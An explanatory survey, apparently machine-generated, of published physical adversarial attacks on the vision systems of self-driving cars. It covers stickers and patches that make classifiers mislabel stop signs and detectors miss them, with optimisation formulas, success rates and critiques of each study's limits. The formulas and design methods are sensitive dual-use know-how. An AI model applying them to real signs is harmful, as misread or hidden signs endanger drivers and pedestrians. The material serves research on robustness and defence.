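# Physical adversarial attacks on the vision of self-driving cars

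## How a car's cameras read the road, and what an adversarial example is

A physical adversarial attack on a self-driving car is a change to something on or beside the road that makes the car's vision software misread what people still read correctly. The best-known target is a stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a model trained to name road signs identify it as a different sign, though a driver would still have recognized it.

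### From a camera frame to the brakes

The conventional driving system is a chain of separate programs, each working on the output of the one before. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, list the main trained parts as perception, localization, prediction and planning. A controller then turns the plan into steering and braking. (Some newer systems use one trained model from image to path instead.)

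Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 25 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. The car travels a little over half a metre between frames, so the camera takes about 80 images of the sign over the last 45 metres.

Each frame goes first to a detector, a model that searches the whole picture for objects, draws a box around each, and gives it a name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then examine each one, which is usually slower but more accurate. Sign-reading software may also crop the image to the box and pass it to a classifier, a model that names what the cropped image shows.

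The boxes then go to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. A tracker usually registers an object after H consecutive frames with a detection and drops it after R consecutive frames without one, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The open-source driving system Autoware.AI uses H = 3 and R = 5, and one research tracker uses H = 4 and R = 40. At 20 frames a second, 40 frames is two seconds. A single misread frame therefore changes very little, and an attacker who wants a registered sign to vanish has to prevent its detection for R frames in a row.

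Next the software combines the tracked objects with other evidence. Lidar (a laser scanner) and radar measure distance and shape, and localization works out where the car is, often on a stored map. The extra sensors can help detect a truck that the camera misses, because the truck still reflects laser light. They help less with signs, because a sign's meaning is in its paint. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also notes that obstacle detection can use several sensors, while sign recognition relies mostly on the camera. A map that already records the stop sign would help if the car carries one and nobody has moved the signs at that junction since the survey.

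The planner receives a short record for each object. The record for the stop sign might be "stop sign, 22 metres ahead, right of the lane, confidence 0.94". The planner uses these records and the predicted movements of other road users to pick a path and a speed, and the controller works out the throttle, brake and steering commands. The planner doesn't receive the image, and the record has no field for stickers, rust or odd colours. If the label is "speed limit 45", the planner will treat the object as a speed limit of 45 unless the map or a later check contradicts it.

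Many detection errors never affect how the car drives. Shen and colleagues point out that a missed object may be too far away to matter for braking, or that the tracker may keep following the object through the frames where the detector misses it.

### Who is driving

Whether a person can catch the error depends on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. Automated lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, is a Level 1 function. At Level 2 the car does both, but the person is still the driver and must supervise constantly, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign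 PAVE.

At Level 3, the system drives under set conditions, and the person must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver inside a limited service area, which is how driverless taxis operate. Level 5 would need no human driver in any area.

Most cars sold to private buyers are Level 2 or below. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tells consumers that even the highest level available to them requires their full attention. Germany is a partial exception, because in 2021 it approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

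Traffic sign recognition, which detects signs by camera and passes them to the driver's display or to the driving software, is common well below Level 3. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. A false reading that only appears on the dashboard misinforms a driver who can also see the sign, but if the function feeds the speed control, or if nobody is behind the wheel, a false reading can directly affect how the car drives.

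### The smallest change that flips the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and a formal definition. Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) for the label that a classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a change d that solves this problem:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with every value of x + d still between 0 and 1.

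The altered image x + d is the adversarial example. The size of the change is ‖d‖, measured either as the straight-line distance over all pixels or as the largest change to any one pixel. In a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x + d) = l, where l is a label the attacker chooses. A small ‖d‖ is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label, but this proxy works badly for printed stickers.

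Szegedy and colleagues found such changes for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. When noise was so heavy that people could hardly read a set of handwritten digits, the network still identified 51% of them correctly. An adversarial change with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

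*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to show that a very small change to an image can alter a model's answer. In a simple numerical version, the model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the clean image scores +2. An attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.004, which is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The attacker shifts it down where the weight is positive and up where the weight is negative, so each shift lowers the total by 0.00004.

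| Pixel values in the image | Fall in the total, shifts chosen by weight | Typical change in the total, shifts up or down at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 30,000 | 1.2 | 0.007 |
| 120,000 | 4.8 | 0.014 |

A colour image 200 pixels square has 120,000 values. A simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight, add the results, and choose a label by whether the total is positive or negative. If an attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, it can fall from +2 to −2.8 and flip the label, though nobody could see the difference in the image. The total changes by ε·m·n, where ε is the shift per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of n.

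A deep network has no single list of weights. It does have a gradient at each image, which gives the response of the training error J to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues put the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's internal parameters and y for the true label. This "fast gradient sign method" needs one calculation per image. When ε was set to 0.25 for handwritten digits, people could see the change but still read the digits easily. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that a much larger network gave a photograph.

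### Why trained models have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks behave too much like linear models, because their designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. The method works even though it takes little computation, which supports this view. Similar errors across models also support it. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

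The arithmetic is undisputed for linear models, but researchers disagree about how much of a deep network it covers. The table above keeps the weights and the clean score fixed as the image grows. In a trained model, the clean score may grow too, in which case a bigger image is no easier to flip. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a geometric alternative, in which the boundary between two classes tilts so that it runs close to the real images along directions in which those images hardly vary.

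*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear account more directly. It measured how often the slope of a network's output changes along a straight line away from an image. The slope changed more often in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one, the reverse of what the linear account assumes. Strict linearity therefore looks like the weaker part of the 2014 argument. The number of dimensions may still matter, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that it does.

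In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is clearly positive, which means that it predicts the label. It is robust if the average of y·g(x + d) stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst allowed change d for each image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will pick up faint patterns that predict the label on real photographs, even though people do not use them and a tiny change can reverse them.

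To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class. They then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person the new labels look wrong, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the wrong class was random, and 43.7% when each class always took the same wrong label. Normal training gives 95.3% and guessing gives 10%. The 43.7% is stronger evidence, because in that version every visible cue in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer.

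Networks therefore use predictive patterns of this kind, but these patterns may not account for all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a construction that does not rely on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the supposedly alien patterns are fragments of things people use, such as a cat's whiskers. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field still had no consensus on the mechanism.

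The dispute matters for cars. If an attack exploits a pattern in the data, models from different manufacturers may well have learned the same pattern, so one sticker could work on several of them. An attack that exploits a flaw in one model's weights would more likely work only on that model.

### Goals, access and success rates

Attacks on sign recognition have different aims. A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, while an appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there. A third kind, like the stickers in the opening example, makes the model mislabel a sign that it still registers.

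The definition of an appearing attack needs one more condition, because otherwise holding up a real stop sign would count. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people do not perceive the object as the target sign and that it looks unremarkable in the street. One older design with the word STOP on it failed the first requirement because 68% of the people asked took it for a stop sign.

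In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inner workings of the target model and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker lacks this knowledge. Shen and colleagues found that 66.7% of the attacks they surveyed assumed white-box access and only 9.3% assumed black-box access. The rest assumed partial knowledge. Carmakers do not publish their models, so an attack on a car on sale would realistically be black-box.

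Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means they build the attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the hidden one. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small digit-reading models in 2013. Changes that fooled one model on every image caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair.

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. Counting frames gives a very different number from counting trials. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of the frames during an approach, the model still detects the sign in about eight of the 80 frames in the earlier example, and a system that needs only three or four detections in a row may well register it.

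The range of distances matters just as much. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues re-created a sticker attack on stop signs and filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4. The detector, an older version of YOLO, missed the altered sign in 71.2% of cases, averaged over nine distance bands. The detection rates in their table for a clean sign give an average miss rate of about 66%, so the attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the matching figure for an unaltered sign. Beyond 20 metres the detector found practically nothing, with or without stickers. Between 5 and 10 metres, the stickers cut detection only from 100% to 90%.

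### Why a printed alteration is harder than a digital one

A digital attacker edits pixel values after the camera has recorded them. A printed alteration must still work after the printing, the weather, and the camera's lens and sensor have distorted it, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that what works digitally often fails in the physical world. A passing shadow would be enough to hide a change of one brightness step. Physical attackers therefore make visible changes. They use strong colours in a limited area, called a patch, and rely on people to take it for graffiti, dirt or decoration.

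Distance is a major reason why adversarial patterns on signs lose their effect. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width s = f·L/D, where f here is the focal length of the camera. At 40 metres the sign is a quarter as wide as at 10 metres and covers a sixteenth of the pixels, so fine detail in the pattern blurs. The viewing angle also changes as the car passes a roadside sign. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for moving the camera straight towards the sign, which cars do not do.

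Sun, shade and headlamps alter the colours of a printed pattern, and the camera's automatic exposure alters them again. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, so some of the computed pattern's colours print wrong. The attacker also has no control over the background, whereas a digital attacker can change every pixel in the frame.

The standard way to make a patch work in many conditions is to simulate a range of sizes, angles and lighting, and search for the one pattern with the best average result. Designing for a wider range can reduce that average. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a patch designed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide had an average success rate of 70.5% across distances from 4 to 35 metres, compared with 51.9% for one designed for 30 to 416 pixels. The second patch did far better between 4 and 5 metres, but had almost no success between 5 and 20 metres.

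## Stickers that change how a stop sign is classified, 2016–2018

Before 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks gave the altered image to the model as a file, with every pixel value intact. Nobody had checked whether an adversarial image would still fool a model after being printed and photographed. If this process always destroyed the effect, road signs would be safe from this kind of attack.

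### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, to fool Inception v3, a classifier trained on that collection. They printed each altered image beside its original on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped the images out of the photographs, and Inception v3 classified them.

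The experiment compared three ways of computing the change. The "fast" method, also called the gradient-sign method, takes a single step. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label the classifier rates least probable, which for a picture of a dog might be "aeroplane". No pixel value changed by more than 16 levels on the 256-level brightness scale, a difference that people see as slight noise or don't notice.

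The table gives the share of randomly chosen images that the classifier named correctly.

| Method and largest change per pixel | Altered image, as a file | Altered image, printed and photographed | Original image, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 steps | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast, 2 steps | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16 steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least-likely class, 16 steps | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

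The fast method, the simplest attack, survived printing best. With pixel values changed by up to 16 steps, it reduced the classifier's accuracy as much on paper as on screen. The least-likely class method fooled the classifier almost every time as a digital file, but after printing it lowered accuracy by only 11 percentage points.

Kurakin and colleagues also measured a "destruction rate", the share of images that fooled the classifier as files but no longer did so after being printed and photographed. It was 12.5% for the fast method at 16 steps and 72.2% for the least-likely class method. They suggest that the iterative methods find subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which a camera disrupts. A second test supports this explanation. When they used only images that the classifier had misread with at least 80% confidence as files, the destruction rate for the least-likely class method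 rose to 87.5%.

They then applied distortions one at a time in software to see which ones weakened the attack. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. But blur, noise and image compression stopped up to 80% or 90% of the images made by the iterative methods from fooling the classifier.

Some adversarial examples survive being photographed, even when the attacker makes no allowance for the camera. Kurakin and colleagues expected that an attack which modelled the camera would do better, and a later repeat of their experiment supports this. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed changes computed only on the digital image, and that the classifier then named the pictures correctly. When the attack used the classifier's outputs for the photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The two experiments differ on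 how much of a purely digital attack's effect survives printing, so the 2016 figures may depend on the particular equipment and model.

The 2016 test did not resemble road conditions. The camera pointed almost straight at the page, and the attacker had altered the whole picture, including the background. Other researchers soon printed road sign images with invisible changes on A4 paper. They concluded in *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* that adversarial examples do not work in the physical world.

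### Optimising over many views at once

That conclusion held only for changes designed for a single view. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called expectation over transformation, which designs changes for a range of views.

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that gives the target label l the highest probability, P(l | x′), while x′ stays close to the original x. The new method first defines a set T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of size, changes of brightness and camera noise. Each transformation t turns the attacker's image x′ into the picture t(x′) that the classifier would receive. The method then looks for the single x′ that solves this problem:

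maximise the average over t of [ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a confident wrong answer. The second penalises visible change, which Athalye and colleagues measure in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the search works with samples:

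1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and run the classifier on the results.
3. Calculate how the bracketed score would respond to a small change in each pixel of x′. This requires tracing the effect back through the transformation as well as through the classifier.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move x′ a little in the direction that raises the score.
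5. Reset any pixel values that have left the valid range, draw new transformations and repeat.

The logarithm heavily penalizes a pattern for any view in which it fails. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in two views and 0.01 in a third, while another gives it 0.60 in all three. The first has a higher average probability (0.66 against 0.60) but a much lower average logarithm (−1.54 against −0.51), so the search will favor the second.

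In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images, each with a random target label, and tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the views. They extended the method to solid objects by treating computer rendering as another transformation. Each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, so the gradient is easy to compute. Across 200 simulated objects, the classifier gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of views, with wide variation between objects.

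They then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59% and labelled it correctly in 10%. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

These results show that one fixed pattern can work from many angles and in different light, but they are much weaker evidence that it can work across a range of distances. The simulated camera for the printed objects stood between 2.5 and 3.0 units away, so the farthest view was only 1.2 times as far as the nearest. For a car that approaches a sign from 45 metres to 4, that ratio is more than 11. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change,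 and the method doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work for views outside the chosen range.

### How RP2 designs a pattern for a real sign

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, worked on the same problem at the same time, but with actual road signs. A revised version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, appeared at a computer vision conference in 2018. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, starts from photographs of a real sign at various distances and angles and in different light. For k such photographs x₁ to xₖ, it looks for one change d that solves this problem:

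minimise λ · ‖M·d‖ + NPS(M·d) + (1/k) · Σ J(xᵢ + M·d, l)

The mask M is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the pattern may alter the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying d by M removes any change outside the permitted area, so the background, which the attacker cannot control, stays unchanged.

The first term is the size of the change, weighted by λ. A larger λ favours a fainter pattern.

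The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to every colour on a list of printable ones, then adds up the results. If a colour is on the list, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. With a printer that can produce only black (0) and white (1), white scores 1 × 0 = 0 and mid-grey scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the search moves towards black and white. The score comes from an earlier attack on face recognition, in which researchers printed adversarial patterns on the frames of glasses.

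The third term is the average error over the photographs. J is the same training error that the gradient-sign method uses, measured against the attacker's target label l. It is small when the classifier confidently labels the sign "speed limit 45", and averaging it over all k photographs favours a pattern that works from many positions. The 2018 version also averages over synthetic views, which brings it close to expectation over transformation. The main difference is that expectation over transformation simulates its views, while this method also uses real photographs. Athalye and colleagues object that photographing every target many times is laborious and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to solid objects. But real photographs capture effects of the lens, the sensor and the daylight, including some that nobody thought to simulate.

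Evtimov and colleagues used the mask to control how the alteration would look to people. For the poster attack, the mask was an octagon that covered the entire stop sign. With so many pixels to alter, each change could be small, and the printed poster looked like a faded sign. For the sticker attacks, the mask covered a much smaller area, which required strong changes in colour. They therefore shaped the mask like graffiti or abstract art, arguing that graffiti on signs is common and people have learned to ignore it. This argument is plausible, but it rests on everyday experience rather than a measurement of what drivers notice.

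### The two classifiers and the two tests

No public classifier for US road signs existed, so Evtimov and colleagues trained one. They used the 17 most common sign types in LISA, a collection of US road sign images, which gave them 4,083 training images. They resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns) and one output layer. The network classified 91% of the test images correctly.

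The second classifier had more layers and was trained on a larger German collection with 43 sign types. The researchers had no German stop signs to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the collection with American ones. This classifier reached 95.7% accuracy.

In the lab test, a stationary camera photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees, with the wide angles only at close range. For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove along a straight track at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until the car had passed the sign. They cropped every tenth frame to the sign and ran the classifier on the result.

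An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the exact target label and had also classified the unaltered sign correctly from the matching position. Views in which the classifier would have failed anyway therefore did not count as successes. The matching was looser in the drive-by test because the frames of the unaltered sign came from a separate drive.

| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Target label | Successes in lab images | Successes in video frames |
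|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signs | Poster over the whole sign | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| US signs | Stickers shaped like graffiti | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | — |
| US signs | Black and white stickers, abstract art | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| German signs | Stickers, abstract art | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

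The poster did best, as one would expect when the attacker can alter every part of the sign, but it is less practical than stickers because someone has to cover the sign with a full-size print. Of the two sticker designs for the US classifier, one succeeded on more of the lab images than the other, by a third of the total, so the outline chosen for camouflage affects success. The 2018 version adds a right-turn sign, a microwave oven and a coffee mug to show that the method is not specific to stop signs.

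The samples are small. Fifteen successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, and 33 frames from one video are weaker evidence than 33 separate drives because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Still, chance can't explain these results, because the classifier had 17 possible labels and repeatedly assigned a real outdoor sign the one the attackers had picked in advance. That is enough to refute the general claim that adversarial examples fail in the physical world.

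### How far these results reach

The experiment did not test any car's own software, although Autoblog (2017) reported in August that the researchers had worked out how to "hack self-driving cars". In the drive-by test, a phone in the car recorded video and the classifier processed it after the drive, so its labels did not affect the car's braking. Evtimov and colleagues placed the rest of the driving system outside the scope of their work. Other researchers did not try RP2 in full driving systems or on production cars until later.

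The attackers also had white-box access. Evtimov and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a good defence should withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. They add that a black-box attacker could rely on transfer, but they did not measure how well transfer works for stickers, so their results include no success rate for an attack on a carmaker's hidden model.

The classifier was also much simpler than the detectors in cars. It had four layers and 17 possible answers, and it classified each sign from about a thousand pixels. Even without an attack, it misclassified roughly one test image in eleven.

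The cropping may matter most. The researchers cut the sign out of each frame, so no detector had to find it first. Cropping and resizing also remove much of the effect of distance. This classifier always received a 32-pixel square mostly filled by the sign, so near and far views looked much alike as long as the sign was more than 32 pixels wide in the original frame. A detector has to recognize the sign at every size. The same researchers soon made stickers that hid a stop sign from the YOLO detector in almost every frame of a test video, according to their post on Robohub, but they had to design a new pattern for it.

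The lab distances were also short, with 12 of the 15 positions within 20 feet (6 metres) of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance from 30 mph at about 45 feet, farther than any of the lab positions. At that speed, a car that has not begun to brake by 40 feet will overrun the sign even if it reads the sign correctly from there on, so the misreadings that could cause an accident are the earlier ones. The drive-by test covered the longer distances, but its headline figure is a single percentage for the whole approach.

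RP2 is still a standard test for classifiers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared several patch attacks and found that a variant of RP2 was the most effective.

### Edge patches, 2025

Stickers across the middle of a sign cover the numbers and symbols that drivers look at. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the alteration to the border. Their mask is a thin ring that follows the outline of the sign and takes up less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network generates the ring's pattern. Its training uses expectation over transformation, with four random views per step, and penalises colours and textures that differ from the surrounding sign. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

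The researchers trained the generator with white-box access to four classifiers, each of which correctly identified 97% to 99% of ordinary test images. Before printing, the attack's best success rates ranged from 80% to 92% across the classifiers. For the physical test, they chose the altered signs that had transferred best between classifiers, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees. They cropped the photographs before classification. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs on the classifier it was built for, and in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% on the other three.

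This partly removes two of the limits on the 2017 result. Three of the four classifiers are standard, much larger networks, and the transfer figures show that a printed pattern can fool a model even when it was designed without using that model's inner workings. The figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers printed only the patterns that had transferred best, and all four models had learned from the same collection of signs, whereas a carmaker's model would have different training data.

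The signs were again cropped, so the attack was not tested against a detector, and the test did not involve a vehicle. In some respects it was easier than the 2017 drive-by test, which used a full-size sign outdoors and required one particular wrong label. A sign as wide as an A4 sheet looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 75-centimetre sign does from a little over 5 metres, and the success rate was already falling as the camera moved back. Ji and colleagues have measured the ring's subtlety only with image-similarity formulas and have not yet tested whether people overlook it. They list a study with human observers and tests on sign detection as future work.

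## Hiding real signs and creating false ones, 2017–2025

The RP2 stickers fooled a classifier that received a cropped image of the sign. A car first has to find the sign in frames taken from many distances. In 2017 a group at the University of Illinois argued that this added difficulty would defeat the attacks of the time.

### The objection, and the reply

For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car and cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign. They used three methods to alter each crop to fool YOLO, allowing visible changes, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

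At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of clean prints and 29% of those altered by the strongest method. At 1.5 metres the attack had practically no effect, with detection rates of 28% for clean prints and 27% for altered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only over a small range of distances, and that a majority vote over the frames would correct the error.

They also made larger prints, though still smaller than a real stop sign. They attached these to a real sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. In one run, YOLO classified an altered print as a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. In the other runs, its results for altered and clean prints were similar.

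The 1.5-metre comparison is weak evidence, because YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints too. One result even suggested the opposite. The group had altered another 30 signs to fool a sign classifier, and with one method YOLO found only 7% of these prints at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns, which are easier to see from farther away. The sample is small, but the result suggests that distance mainly destroys fine patterns. The group also conceded that its attack on YOLO was not ideal, because it tried to change every number in the detector's output, including box positions.

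In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 researchers' pictures and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The RP2 patterns had fooled a small classifier, but they did not fool these standard detectors. The group left open whether someone could design a pattern to fool a detector, and claimed only that nobody had yet produced one.

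Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), a group that included the RP2 researchers, replied in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which presented stickers designed to fool YOLO v2. In their short video, YOLO detected the stop sign only when the camera was close to it. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design, also missed the sign in many frames. They gave no success rates and withheld the algorithm, so other researchers could not check much of the work. In the same month, three of the objectors published their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the changes had to be large.

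### Why a detector is harder to fool

YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a confidence c that it contains some object, and a probability p for each of the 80 kinds of object the model can detect. The box's score for "stop sign" is c multiplied by p(stop sign). The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, removes near-duplicates and outputs the rest.

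A detector usually places several boxes over the same sign. Suppose five boxes on a stop sign score 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.31, and the threshold is 0.25. To hide the sign, an attacker has to push all five scores below 0.25, because the detector still reports a stop sign if even one stays above it. A classifier gives only one answer per crop, so the attacker has to change only that answer.

The sign also moves across the grid as the car approaches, so different boxes cover it from one frame to the next. In their first trials, Eykholt and colleagues found that a pattern failed once the sign moved from its original place in the image. Lu and colleagues pointed out that attacks are also harder because a detector's boxes rarely fit the object exactly, so the pattern appears shifted and rescaled inside the box, and because the network can use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

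Distance also reduces the number of pixels an attack can alter. For a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, a 75-centimetre stop sign 40 metres away is only 15 pixels wide in the image, and stickers over a quarter of it cover fewer than 50 pixels. The sign itself is also harder to recognise at that size, so distance can help an attacker who wants to hide a real sign, although it hurts one who wants to create a false sign.

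### How the attacker's formula changes

The RP2 formula penalised a pattern when the classifier failed to give the target label. Attacking a detector requires a different penalty, or "loss", which depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a real sign or create a false one.

To hide a stop sign, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image:

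minimise the average over views of max over b of [ c(b) · p(b, stop sign) ]

Here b runs over all the boxes. In the example with five boxes, the search first lowers the highest score, 0.86. Once that score drops below 0.81, the search works on the second box, which now has the highest score. It continues until every box's score is below the threshold.

To create a false sign, the attacker has to raise the score of only one box. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, pick the box k at the spot where the printed pattern appears in the frame:

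minimise the average over views of (1 − c(k)) + β · Σ ( p(k, j) − y(j) )²

The first term falls as the detector's confidence that the box contains an object rises. In the second term, j runs over the possible labels, and y(j) is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for everything else. This term falls as the box's probabilities move towards "stop sign". β sets the balance between the two terms.

### Four attacks that hid signs

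In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. They chose a wrong label for a stop sign and adjusted a pattern on the sign to reduce the classification error against that label, averaged over all the proposed regions. Faster R-CNN prunes its list of regions in a way that provides no gradient, so at each step they ran the first stage, held its regions fixed, and adjusted the pattern using the second stage alone. They also averaged over random sizes, rotations and backgrounds, as in expectation over transformation. They let the pattern change only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the word STOP.

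Indoors, they photographed the printed signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. Faster R-CNN labelled one design "person", as intended, in 13 of the 15 photographs, and another "sports ball" in 6. For the road test, they put a printed sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Across three drives, each with a different design, it identified the printed sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames. In most of the others it detected nothing there, so in practice the attack hid the sign.

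That result is the strongest of the early ones, but Chen and colleagues had replaced the whole sign with a conspicuous print, and thought people would probably notice it. Fainter versions kept the detector from labelling the sign a stop sign in only 2 to 8 of the 15 indoor photographs. The designs transferred erratically to other detectors. The "person" design hid the sign from one of them in 14 of the 15 photographs and from another in none.

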